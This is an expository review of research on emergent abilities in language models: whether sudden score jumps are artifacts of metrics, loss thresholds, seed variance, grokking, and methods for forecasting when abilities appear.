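| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

Raising the share of correct symbols from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the score, while raising it from 90% to 97% adds 39. Somebody who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly learned to do the task, when it had been improving steadily.

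Small tests make this worse. A model that gets half its symbols right will produce about one perfect answer in a thousand, so it will most likely score zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the explanation on four versions of GPT-3, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted only exact answers as right, the familiar jump appeared for answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of symbols that must be inserted, deleted or changed to correct an answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance, and that accuracy fell with the length of the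 answer roughly as the formula implies.

This is good evidence that the small models had been making progress that the usual score didn't register. It is weaker evidence that the progress was steady, since there were only four model sizes, and the largest had about 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the results of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Emergence appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% appeared under one of two methods, an exact match with the right answer or the usual score for multiple-choice questions. But both are among the most common ways to mark a test, so one would expect many of the cases to appear under them anyway.

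LaMDA's outputs were public, so the researchers could rescore the same answers. When they replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

The researchers also produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a reconstruction as a success only if its error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly for some cutoffs. The experiment shows that a score can easily create a jump, but not that the jumps in the survey arose this way.

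There is also a simple statistical worry. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about ten families of models, anyone looking for jumps has nearly 90,000 combinations to search, and a few will look sudden by chance. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the total at around a million, which seems to be a slip.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" says that only some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have others. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, that the mirage exists "only" because of the programmers' choice of metric, but the evidence supports the paper's more limited one.

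### How much of GPT-3's jump this explains

Schaeffer's team didn't test three-digit addition, but the published scores allow a rough check. If each answer has four symbols, a score of 8% corresponds to getting about 53% of the symbols right, and a score of 80% to about 95%. So accuracy per symbol less than doubled while the score rose tenfold.

The paper's illustrative model offers a way to check whether the smaller models were already on course for 80%. It has the loss per symbol falling as a power of the number of parameters, so the negative logarithm of the score must fall as the same power, however many symbols the answer has. This helps because GPT-3 often reads a three-digit number as a single token, which makes it unclear how many symbols to count. The 2.7-billion-parameter version scored under 1%. If its true score was 1%, extrapolating from it and the 13-billion version gives about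 39% at 175 billion. If it was 0.1%, the result is about 62%.

A smooth trend could therefore have taken GPT-3 from getting almost none of the sums right to getting about half right, which would have looked like a dramatic jump. GPT-3 actually did better than that. On this calculation, the scoring method explains most of the surprise but perhaps not all of it. Two data points and an uncertain starting score aren't enough to tell whether the rest was a real acceleration.

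### When only the whole answer counts

An all-or-nothing score measures what people care about when a partly correct answer is useless. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a program with one fatal error doesn't run. In such cases, a sudden rise in the score reflects a sudden rise in the model's usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best way of scoring arguably depends on human preferences.

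Edit distance, the smoother score, can rank a numerically closer answer below one that is further off. If the right answer is 5,000, it gives 9,000 a better score than 4,999, because 9,000 has one wrong digit and 4,999 has four. It is useful for detecting progress in a model that can't yet do sums, but few people would use it to define skill at arithmetic.

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the Stanford work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. I think one reason is that if users need the whole answer to be right, a smooth rise in accuracy per symbol reassures only people who were measuring it beforehand.

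### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, found jumps that a smoother score did not remove (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each model every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. They then plotted the scores against loss instead of model size.

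On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Two of these four used exam questions (MMLU and a Chinese counterpart), and two used school mathematics problems, one in English and one in Chinese. The researchers think scores on these four start rising later because the questions are harder.

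The threshold for the exam questions stayed where it was when the analysis was repeated with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score. The Brier score improved a little earlier, but only towards 0.75, which is what a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The model had therefore learned to stop being confidently wrong without learning any answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) draws the general lesson that a continuous score isn't enough, and that it also has to be compared with what a model could get without mastering the task.

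Scores on another benchmark, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, which suggests that the models were not just learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems. The team marked those only by exact answers, so the original objection still applies to them.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This fits the earlier cases too. With the amount of training text fixed, Hoffmann's formula can be written as

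*L*(*N*) = *E* + (*N*₀/*N*)^α,

where *E* now includes the data term and *N*₀ is a constant. If the ability begins at a loss of η, it begins at a size of

*N* = *N*₀ / (η − *E*)^(1/α).

A threshold in the loss therefore appears as a threshold in model size, which depends on the amount of training text. Small errors in the estimates can also change the estimated size considerably. If α is 0.35, overestimating η − *E* by 10% lowers the estimated size by about a quarter.

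Scores begin to climb at the threshold, but more gradually than the word "emergence" suggests. A forecaster who has seen only the flat part of the curve can still be misled into expecting no improvement.

Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested models on sequences they had to recall and continue. Larger models learned to resume a sequence after fewer training examples, but nearly all sizes did so at about the same loss, 0.065. The smallest model was an exception in one version of the test. The ability to continue a sequence after resuming it was separate and appeared earlier, at a loss of a little over 0.1.

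The figure of 2.2 can't be carried over to models trained on other text, and finding one threshold doesn't imply that there are more to come, as Du and colleagues point out.

### The same model, trained twice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training one model at each size. A *random seed* is the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Two runs with different seeds but the same design, data and settings usually end with almost the same loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that the resulting models can still have very different abilities.

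Researchers trained small networks to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that mostly added the longer numbers correctly and a group that mostly failed. With one seed, accuracy jumped as the networks grew, while with another it rose almost in a straight line.

The share of successful networks increased gradually with size, but a conventional graph, which plots one model at each size, can still show a sudden jump. Suppose a fifth of runs learn the skill at one size and four fifths at the next. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 64% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, as if the ability had appeared suddenly. The developer also has a 4% chance of seeing the reverse.

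A sudden change did occur, but at a smaller size than that at which most networks succeeded. A clearly successful group appeared among networks with three layers but never among those with one or two. So it seems that a network needs a minimum size to learn the skill, and that over a range of sizes above that minimum, whether it learns the skill depends on luck.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether scoring each answer as either exactly right or wrong had created the two groups. They instead measured the loss on the worst symbol in each answer, which changes continuously, and still found two groups.

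They also tried something closer to a real language model. Training one from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of published models, reset the last layers to random values, and trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored roughly 25% or more. The loss on the MMLU answers also split into two groups, while the training loss clustered around a single value.

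This result is narrow because most of the jump was in the ability to follow the test's format. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores near zero is failing to give one of the four permitted answers, rather than showing ignorance of law or physics. The result also comes from resetting a few layers of a finished model, which is different from training a new one.

A third experiment is harder to attribute to measurement. Networks had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the test included sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most six-layer networks got all of these sentences right and some got all of them wrong, because they had learned different rules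 from the same data.

Nobody trains the largest models 80 times, so it isn't known whether they vary as much. If they do, even a developer with a perfect scaling curve could predict only the odds that the next model will have a given ability.

### Learning the rule late

None of this explains what happens inside a network when an ability appears. In one well-studied process, the network first memorises the answers and only much later learns the rule.

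In a 2022 paper, Power, Burda and colleagues gave the name *grokking* to a network's delayed success on examples it was not trained on. They trained small networks on part of a table of arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, then tested them on the rest. With 97 numbers on the clock, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. In one experiment on division, the network had learned its training examples almost perfectly within a thousand training steps but was still failing on the others. It needed close to a million steps to get those right.

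In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network was doing. Their network had learned to add by treating numbers as angles and combining rotations, much as one can add hours by turning the hand of a clock. Training penalised large parameters, so it slowly favoured this general method, which needs smaller parameters than a memorised table does. The parts of the network that carried out the rotations grew gradually while the test score stayed low. The score rose sharply late in this process, as the network lost its memorised answers.

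Performance on new sums therefore changed abruptly. The loss on those sums did too, so a smoother score would not have removed the jump. But the model had been changing internally for a long time before that.

It is less clear how often this happens in large language models, which see most of their training text only once and have little chance to memorise it all. Du and colleagues suggest that a model could master one pattern, such as addition, while it is still learning the rest of the text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen its text once. They reported delays between fitting the training data and generalising from it, at different times for different kinds of data. If that is typical, many small transitions would be spread over a training run, and the average loss would not show them.

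Grokking happens during a single training run, whereas the survey's jumps are between models of different sizes. The two can be connected, because larger models often learn a task in fewer steps. If a developer trains a larger and a smaller model on the same amount of text, the larger one may pass the transition before training ends and the smaller one may not.

### Abilities that need several skills

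A model can also fail at a task because it lacks one of several skills the task requires. To add three-digit numbers, it has to recognise a request for a sum, add the digits in each column, carry, and write the result in the right order. A model that can do everything except carry gets about 30% of random sums right, because the digits in both the units and the tens must add up to less than ten, and 55% of digit pairs do. Learning to carry would raise its score by about 70 points. If the only skill it lacked was recognising a sum, learning that would raise its score from zero to 100%.

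As with the ten-symbol answer, probabilities multiply, but here they multiply in the network instead of in the marking. Partial credit may not reveal the progress, because a model that can add columns perfectly but doesn't recognise the question may not get a single digit right.

In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed a general theory of this, in which networks learn many separate pieces of skill or knowledge, called *quanta*, and larger networks learn more of them. In this theory, a task that needs a particular combination of quanta becomes possible when the network learns the last one. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a very interesting hypothesis and accept that some abilities may appear abruptly, even if others only seem to.

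*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) provides more direct evidence from small networks. On a set of basic algorithmic tasks, the loss hardly improved over a wide range of compute and then fell abruptly. Before the fall, the networks had already developed internal representations of intermediate steps, which did not lower the loss by themselves. Disabling individual representations damaged performance, so the networks depended on them. Critics of emergence recommend the loss as a smooth measure, but here it barely changed while the networks were learning these representations.

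*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures of another small network, including the length of the words it produced, shifted at the same time. It is hard to attribute that to a particular way of scoring. But we can't tell from the simultaneous shift alone which of the two processes caused it, if either did.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

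Much of the dispute persists because people use "emergent" for three different claims. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a yes-or-no score but improves steadily on a finer one, and the answer depends on which of the three claims is meant.

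The first claim, that the rise is sharp, is true of some abilities and false of others. All-or-nothing scores and small tests explain a good part of the reported jumps, probably including most of GPT-3's. Experiments with small networks show that sharp changes also occur under continuous measures. For large models, the best evidence is Du's thresholds, which show improvement starting at a certain point rather than arriving all at once.

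There is good evidence that people didn't forecast the rise. Nobody seems to have predicted GPT-3's score on three-digit sums before OpenAI trained the model, and OpenAI's researchers were wrong about the cause of its failure on word meanings. Lourie's finding that only 39% of tasks followed a simple trend suggests that such surprises weren't confined to a few famous cases. But contrary to Wei's definition, an ability can be absent in smaller models and still be predictable from them. A smoother score may reveal a trend that the usual one hides, so someone using it might have predicted an ability that surprised everyone.

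The third claim, that the ability is new in kind, is the hardest to test. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) observes that some researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it, and gives analogical and legal reasoning as examples. An ability can be emergent in this sense without appearing abruptly or unexpectedly. The paper also mentions the argument that many supposedly new abilities come from later training to follow instructions, combined with a single ability, learning from examples in the prompt, which improves predictably with model size.

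Test scores can't settle whether sudden new abilities are real, because a model can reach the same score by different methods. When OpenAI's researchers asked the GPT-3 models who the first and second presidents of the United States were, the smallest gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones treated the question as one about presidents but favoured George Washington for both. Only the largest got both right. The loss on the right answers fell smoothly as the models got larger, even though they seem to have gone from not understanding the question to half understanding it to answering it.

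To show that an ability is new in kind, researchers have to find a new method inside the network, as Nanda's team did for addition on a clock. They have good evidence of such methods in small networks but little in large ones. OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters, so outsiders can't check whether the 175-billion-parameter version adds differently from the 13-billion-parameter version or uses the same method with fewer mistakes.

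## Can the point at which an ability appears be forecast?

When small models score zero on a test, or no better than guessing, forecasters have no trend to extend. Researchers have tried to get around this by finding conditions in which small models do show progress. They give a model thousands of attempts, some training on the task, or part of the answer, then use the results to predict how a larger model would do without help. This has worked for modest increases in compute, and in one case for a thousandfold increase, but the forecasts were mostly for models that already existed.

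### Sampling until something works

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A model that seems unable to do a task may still succeed occasionally.

Suppose a small model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering each question on a test correctly. On a 100-question test with one attempt per question, it will score zero about 99% of the time. If the developer lets it try every question 1,000 times, it will succeed about ten times in 100,000 attempts. The developer can then estimate the success rate, but only roughly, because chance could easily produce seven or thirteen successes instead.

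To extrapolate, the developer needs the success rate of at least one more model. Suppose a model four times as large succeeds about 100 times in 100,000 attempts. The negative logarithm of the success rate has then fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls as a power of model size, it will fall by another quarter of its value each time the size quadruples.

| Size, relative to the smallest model | Success rate | Chance of scoring zero on 100 questions |
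|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (measured) | 0.01% | 99% |
| 4 (measured) | 0.1% | 90% |
| 16 (forecast) | 0.6% | 57% |
| 64 (forecast) | 2.1% | 13% |
| 256 (forecast) | 5.4% | 0.4% |

The first three models would most likely each score zero on an ordinary test. But the forecast depends heavily on the smallest model's few successes. With seven successes instead of ten, the forecast for the largest model would be 7.4%, and with thirteen it would be 4.2%.

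*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method called PassUntil. For each question, a program samples answers until one or two are right or it reaches a limit, such as 100,000 attempts. It then estimates the success rate by dividing successes by attempts. Stopping early saves computation on easy questions, but it makes the estimates too high on average. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the program stops at the first success, the average estimate is about nine times the true rate, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. The bias is smaller for stronger models, so it could also distort the trend across models.

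The team trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. They tried fitting one curve to the whole test and a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models rarely got right, they also used the loss on the right answer.

| Test | Actual score | Forecast, one curve | Forecast, curve per question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
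| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and other text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the forecast with a separate curve for each question was off by 0.05% of the actual score. The same method was off by 19% on the films, so the near-perfect result was probably partly luck. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for fitting, and took about 2.6 times as much compute.

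The method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing hides any small improvement. It also had trouble with eight tasks in which a model must pick up a strange pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows, and the team fitted curves to the results afterwards but didn't forecast them. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models failed even after 100,000 attempts.

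Hu's team proved that if the success rate of each step in a task follows the formula, the success rate of the whole task grows more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step increasingly holds it back. Having several steps therefore doesn't explain the acceleration. The team suggests instead that a network may contain two methods for the same task, and that progress speeds up when the second overtakes the first, much as the rotation method overtook memorised answers in the clock-arithmetic network. Small models would provide little evidence of the second method, so a curve fitted to early progress could be badly wrong. The team calls its test of the two-method explanation superficial.

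### Counting one success in many attempts

Sampling also allows a different score, *pass-at-k*, which is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right per attempt has a pass-at-10,000 score of 63%.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested whether this makes scores easier to forecast. They used Pythia, a published family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from each of two mathematics tests. For each value of *k*, they fitted

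−log(pass-at-*k*) = *E* + *A*/*C*^α,

where *C* is training compute and the other letters are constants that depend on *k*. They then left out the most expensive model and forecast its score from the cheaper ones.

On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, forecasts for one attempt or 100 attempts were reliable only when the lower-compute models used to make them included one with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the score, so a true score of 5% might be forecast as 3.7% or 6.7%. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts required a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute. More attempts raised the models' scores but didn't let the researchers forecast further ahead.

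### Rare outputs from a finished model

Developers have a similar problem with behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests but will occur when millions of people use the model. If something happens once in ten million queries, a test with 10,000 queries will almost certainly miss it, but a billion queries will produce it about a hundred times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) takes the probability that each test query will elicit a rare behaviour and uses an extreme-value distribution to estimate the highest such probability among a much larger number of queries. Engineers similarly estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river records.

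The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the test queries resemble later use. The researchers hope that, for many risks, past queries are similar to future ones, so a developer could take test queries from earlier use or from a small trial release. The forecast may fail if people start using the model in a new way. It also covers only heavier use of the same model, so it doesn't show whether the next model will behave the same way.

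### Training a small model on the task

A developer can also train a weak model on examples of the task, which may bring out an ability that otherwise appears only in stronger models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used this to forecast when models would have the ability without the extra training.

They took many saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and trained each one on different amounts of task data. For each amount, they fitted a flat line followed by a slope:

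accuracy = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0).

*L* is the copy's pretraining loss, *B* is roughly the level of guessing, and *E* is the loss at which scores start to rise. With more task data, scores start to rise in weaker models, so *E* is higher. The researchers described this shift as

*E*(*D*) = *a*(log *D*)^*b* + *c*,

where *D* is the number of training examples and the other letters are fitted constants. If scores start to rise at a loss of 2.3 after training on 5,000 examples and at 2.1 after 500, they will presumably start at a still lower loss with only a handful. The last step is therefore to set *D* to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without special training, and a scaling law converts it into model size or compute.

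The team tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, by checking the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, and all four were. That margin is generous, because by Hoffmann's formula with the refitted constants, models with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters differ in loss by about 0.1 when both train on a trillion tokens. A forecast could therefore be wrong by a factor of about four in compute and still count as a success, although some of the errors were much smaller.

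To find out how far ahead the method works, Snell and colleagues removed the strongest saved copies until the forecasts failed. On MMLU, they could forecast the start of improvement with 4.3 times less compute than the improvement itself required. The figure was 3.9 times on GSM8K and only about two times on the other two benchmarks. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's programming scores covered a thousandfold difference in compute, but only for problems that the smaller models already solved sometimes.

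Snell's team also made one forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test, and even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. The team forecast that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no LLaMA 2 model is that large.

The researchers don't know why the method works. Training on the task may speed up the learning of a new ability, or it may only bring out one that the model already has. They suspect the method helps less with tasks that combine many skills, such as working as an agent, where a model uses tools over many steps.

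### Giving away part of the answer

Hints have allowed the longest forecasts so far. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make a benchmark gradually easier by raising a *hint level*, *H*. One version gives the model the first part of a worked solution, and another gives it the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger teacher model helps choose each token, and *H* sets the teacher's influence.

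Accuracy rises smoothly with the hint level, even in models that score close to zero without help. The team describes hints and training compute together with one S-shaped curve:

accuracy = max(*F*, *B* + (*A* − *B*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)).

*C* is the logarithm of training compute, *F* is the lowest score, *B* and *A* are the lower and upper ends of the S-curve, and the βs are fitted constants. Because the formula adds the effects of *C* and *H*, raising the hint level by a given amount has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, at every scale. If raising the hint level by 0.1 helps as much as tripling the compute, a small model with a hint level of 0.5 should score about as well as a model with 243 times its compute and no hint. To make a forecast, the researchers fit the curve to small models at many hint levels, then set *H* to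 zero and *C* to the value for the large model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' best test used Delphi, an open family of models built to study scaling. Without hints, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations got at most about 2% of the GSM8K problems right. The largest, trained with 10²³ operations, got 25.9%. They forecast this score to within 3 percentage points using a teacher and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations. An S-curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints missed by 13 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in their main comparison, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

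The result with Delphi depended on training several models with different random seeds for most model sizes. With only one model at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Without a teacher, forecasts based on the two other kinds of hint were far off in opposite directions when the target needed more than ten times the compute. Averaging the two forecasts worked much better and beat the ordinary S-curve in 17 of 19 comparisons, but their errors may not cancel on another test.

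The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model in a family scored zero without hints. The researchers considered these trivial to predict, but a forecaster wouldn't know beforehand that the ability would stay absent. The comparison therefore shows how well hints predict the growth of an ability that did appear, but gives little evidence about false alarms.

This forecasting method also requires correct worked solutions. For Delphi, van Adrichem's team had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write them as the teacher. It was shown the solution to each problem, so it didn't need to be able to solve the problems itself. For other model families, the team used a teacher from the same family, and the forecasts were poor. Those teachers got the answers right but wrote unnatural solutions that sometimes mentioned the solution they had been shown. The team expects that as models improve,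 it will become harder to find problems that have checked solutions and that the best models can't already solve.

### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still give high probabilities to the right steps when it reads an expert's solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) use this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* to measure progress without asking the model to produce an answer. They compute 80 *proxy metrics*, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely ones, with different weights for rare tokens or places where the model is uncertain. They choose the metric that gives the best forecasts within the early part of a training run.

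They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, using versions saved in the first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Over ten multiple-choice tests, forecasts from the proxy metrics had an average error of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The proxy metrics were best on only five of the ten tests, but their worst error was about 7 points, while forecasts from loss and compute each missed by 13 on at least one test.

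This tested how the metric relates to accuracy, so a complete forecast also has to predict the metric itself. Patel and colleagues predicted the metric separately for six harder reasoning tests, over a fourfold increase in compute, with an average error of about 3% of the metric's range. They didn't forecast accuracy on those tests.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried a simpler measure, the probability that a model assigns to the benchmark's worked solutions. On GSM8K, they found nearly the same relation between this probability and the score even when they fitted it only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On harder competition problems, this held only down to about a hundredth. Forecasts from this relation were about as accurate as those from compute. They also require the target model's probability as an input, so forecasting an unbuilt model's score means predicting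 that probability first.

Hu and colleagues at New York University trained a neural network on 144 published training runs to forecast the rest of a run from its first fifth. For each new run, the network received the early test scores and the probabilities that the model being trained gave to individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true later loss. Its uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with its 80% ranges containing the actual score 77.6% of the time.

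The S-shaped curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. Both the network and Patel's accuracy forecasts predict only later points in a run that has already started. They can help a developer decide whether to continue that run, but not forecast a larger model before its training begins.

### Learning from published models

Training a series of small models is expensive, and outsiders rarely have access to a company's own series. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan (2024) used about 100 published models instead. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few general ability scores can summarise most of the differences between them. In this approach, model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability, but models with the same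 general ability perform similarly on a given task.

To forecast performance on a new task, researchers first calculate models' general scores from their results on standard tests. They then use weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating these scores to success on the task, and use the curve to predict how a stronger model will do. Ruan reports that several abilities described as emergent followed such curves and were predictable from small models. GPT-4's performance as an agent was also predictable from its results on simpler tests.

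The GPT-4 result is useful when agent tests are slow or expensive, but it requires GPT-4's scores on the simpler tests, which don't exist until the model does. Forecasting an unbuilt model requires predicting its general scores from its compute. Zhang and colleagues found three general scores that accounted for about 95% of the variation between models on their six benchmarks, but only the first rose clearly with compute. If a task depends mainly on the other two, knowing the compute budget won't help much.

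Forecasts of the model size at which an ability appears can depend heavily on when they are made. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best scores that developers reach after post-training. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit on difficult mathematics problems rose from 3% at the start of the period they studied to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on the early models would have greatly overestimated how large a model must be to solve the mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend refitting the limit when too many new models exceed it, but by then the ability has already appeared.

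### The test has to exist first

Most of these results come from backtests, in which researchers leave out a finished model and forecast its scores from weaker ones, already knowing that the ability appears and which benchmark reveals it. PassUntil's forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter model are an exception, since the team says it could make them before training started, but they extrapolated only a very short distance.

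Even a perfect version of these methods would need someone to name the task. Sampling requires a program that can recognise a right answer. The other methods require someone to supply training examples, worked solutions, or other models' scores on the same task. Hu's network at New York University can forecast performance on tasks that weren't part of its own training, but it still needs the new model's early scores on them.

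With a test for flattery before its GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have sampled thousands of conversations from successive versions and looked for a trend. Without such a test, none of these methods would have given a warning. A rising general ability score might suggest that the next model will be better at many things, but it can't reveal an ability nobody has thought to test.

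## Does prediction survive when the step is a new method and not just more scale?

Researchers fit a scaling law to models that share a *recipe*, meaning a network design, a mixture of training data and a training method. When a developer changes the recipe, the fitted constants may no longer apply, and the formula may leave out what the new method adds. Hoffmann's formula, for example, has no term for how long a model thinks before it answers.

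Developers can forecast the effect of some new methods by trying them on small models first. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining and fitted a scaling law to small models trained with the new recipe. Meta estimates that this recipe matches the abilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. A series of small models was enough to reveal this gain, which a forecast based on the old curve would have missed. Such tests don't help if nobody has thought of the method yet, or if it works only on large models.

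### Reasoning in steps

In 2022, well over a year after OpenAI released GPT-3, researchers at Google described *chain-of-thought prompting*, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In their tests, this raised the share of school mathematics problems that Google's PaLM solved from about 18% to about 57%. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more computation on the problem and read its own intermediate results.

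The researchers hadn't changed PaLM's parameters, so its loss stayed the same. Two models with equal loss may have roughly equal ability, but only if people prompt them the same way.

GPT-3's developers neither planned nor predicted this improvement. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, cites chain-of-thought reasoning as an ability that people discovered long after the model existed. He also quotes Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. According to Amodei, OpenAI hadn't expected GPT-3 to write Python but noticed during training that it could, and learned only from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript.

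Someone who tried reasoning in steps only on small models would probably have wrongly concluded that it didn't work, since it had helped only the larger LaMDA models.

### A second budget

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper that introduced a test of the same name, traces chain-of-thought from a harness that outsiders put around GPT-3 to o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI developed the idea internally, in projects called Q* and Strawberry, and used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length.

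This gave developers two new ways to use compute: on reinforcement learning and on longer thinking for each question. OpenAI planned the change, but pretraining curves did not show how much either use would achieve. Developers still increased this compute quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and describes the methods for scaling it up as still "more art than science".

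They used over 400,000 GPU-hours to put this on a firmer footing (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, had the model attempt each of them 16 times at regular intervals, and recorded the share of correct attempts. They described this pass rate, *R*, as an S-shaped function of the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*:

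*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the pass rate the model would reach with unlimited compute, *M* is the compute at which it has made half of the total gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is.

Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They forecast a ceiling of 64.5% using only the first half. Fitting the curve to the whole run gave 65.5%, within the 2-point margin they had estimated from three repeated runs. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse, giving a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same half.

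This forecast covered only a doubling of compute, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a factor of 10,000. An S-curve is also nearly flat near its ceiling. Suppose the pass rate started at 30% and the curve's midpoint came at 10,000 GPU-hours. With the fitted ceiling and steepness, the formula gives 62.4% at 50,000 hours and 63.8% at 100,000, so a forecast of no further progress would have been off by only 1.4 points. Khatri's team made a slightly longer extrapolation with a larger model, forecasting the result at 45,000 hours from the first 16,000.

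A forecast from the first half of a run also comes too late to help a developer decide whether to start it. But forecasts from shorter runs can help developers choose a recipe, since some methods that look better early on level off at lower performance.

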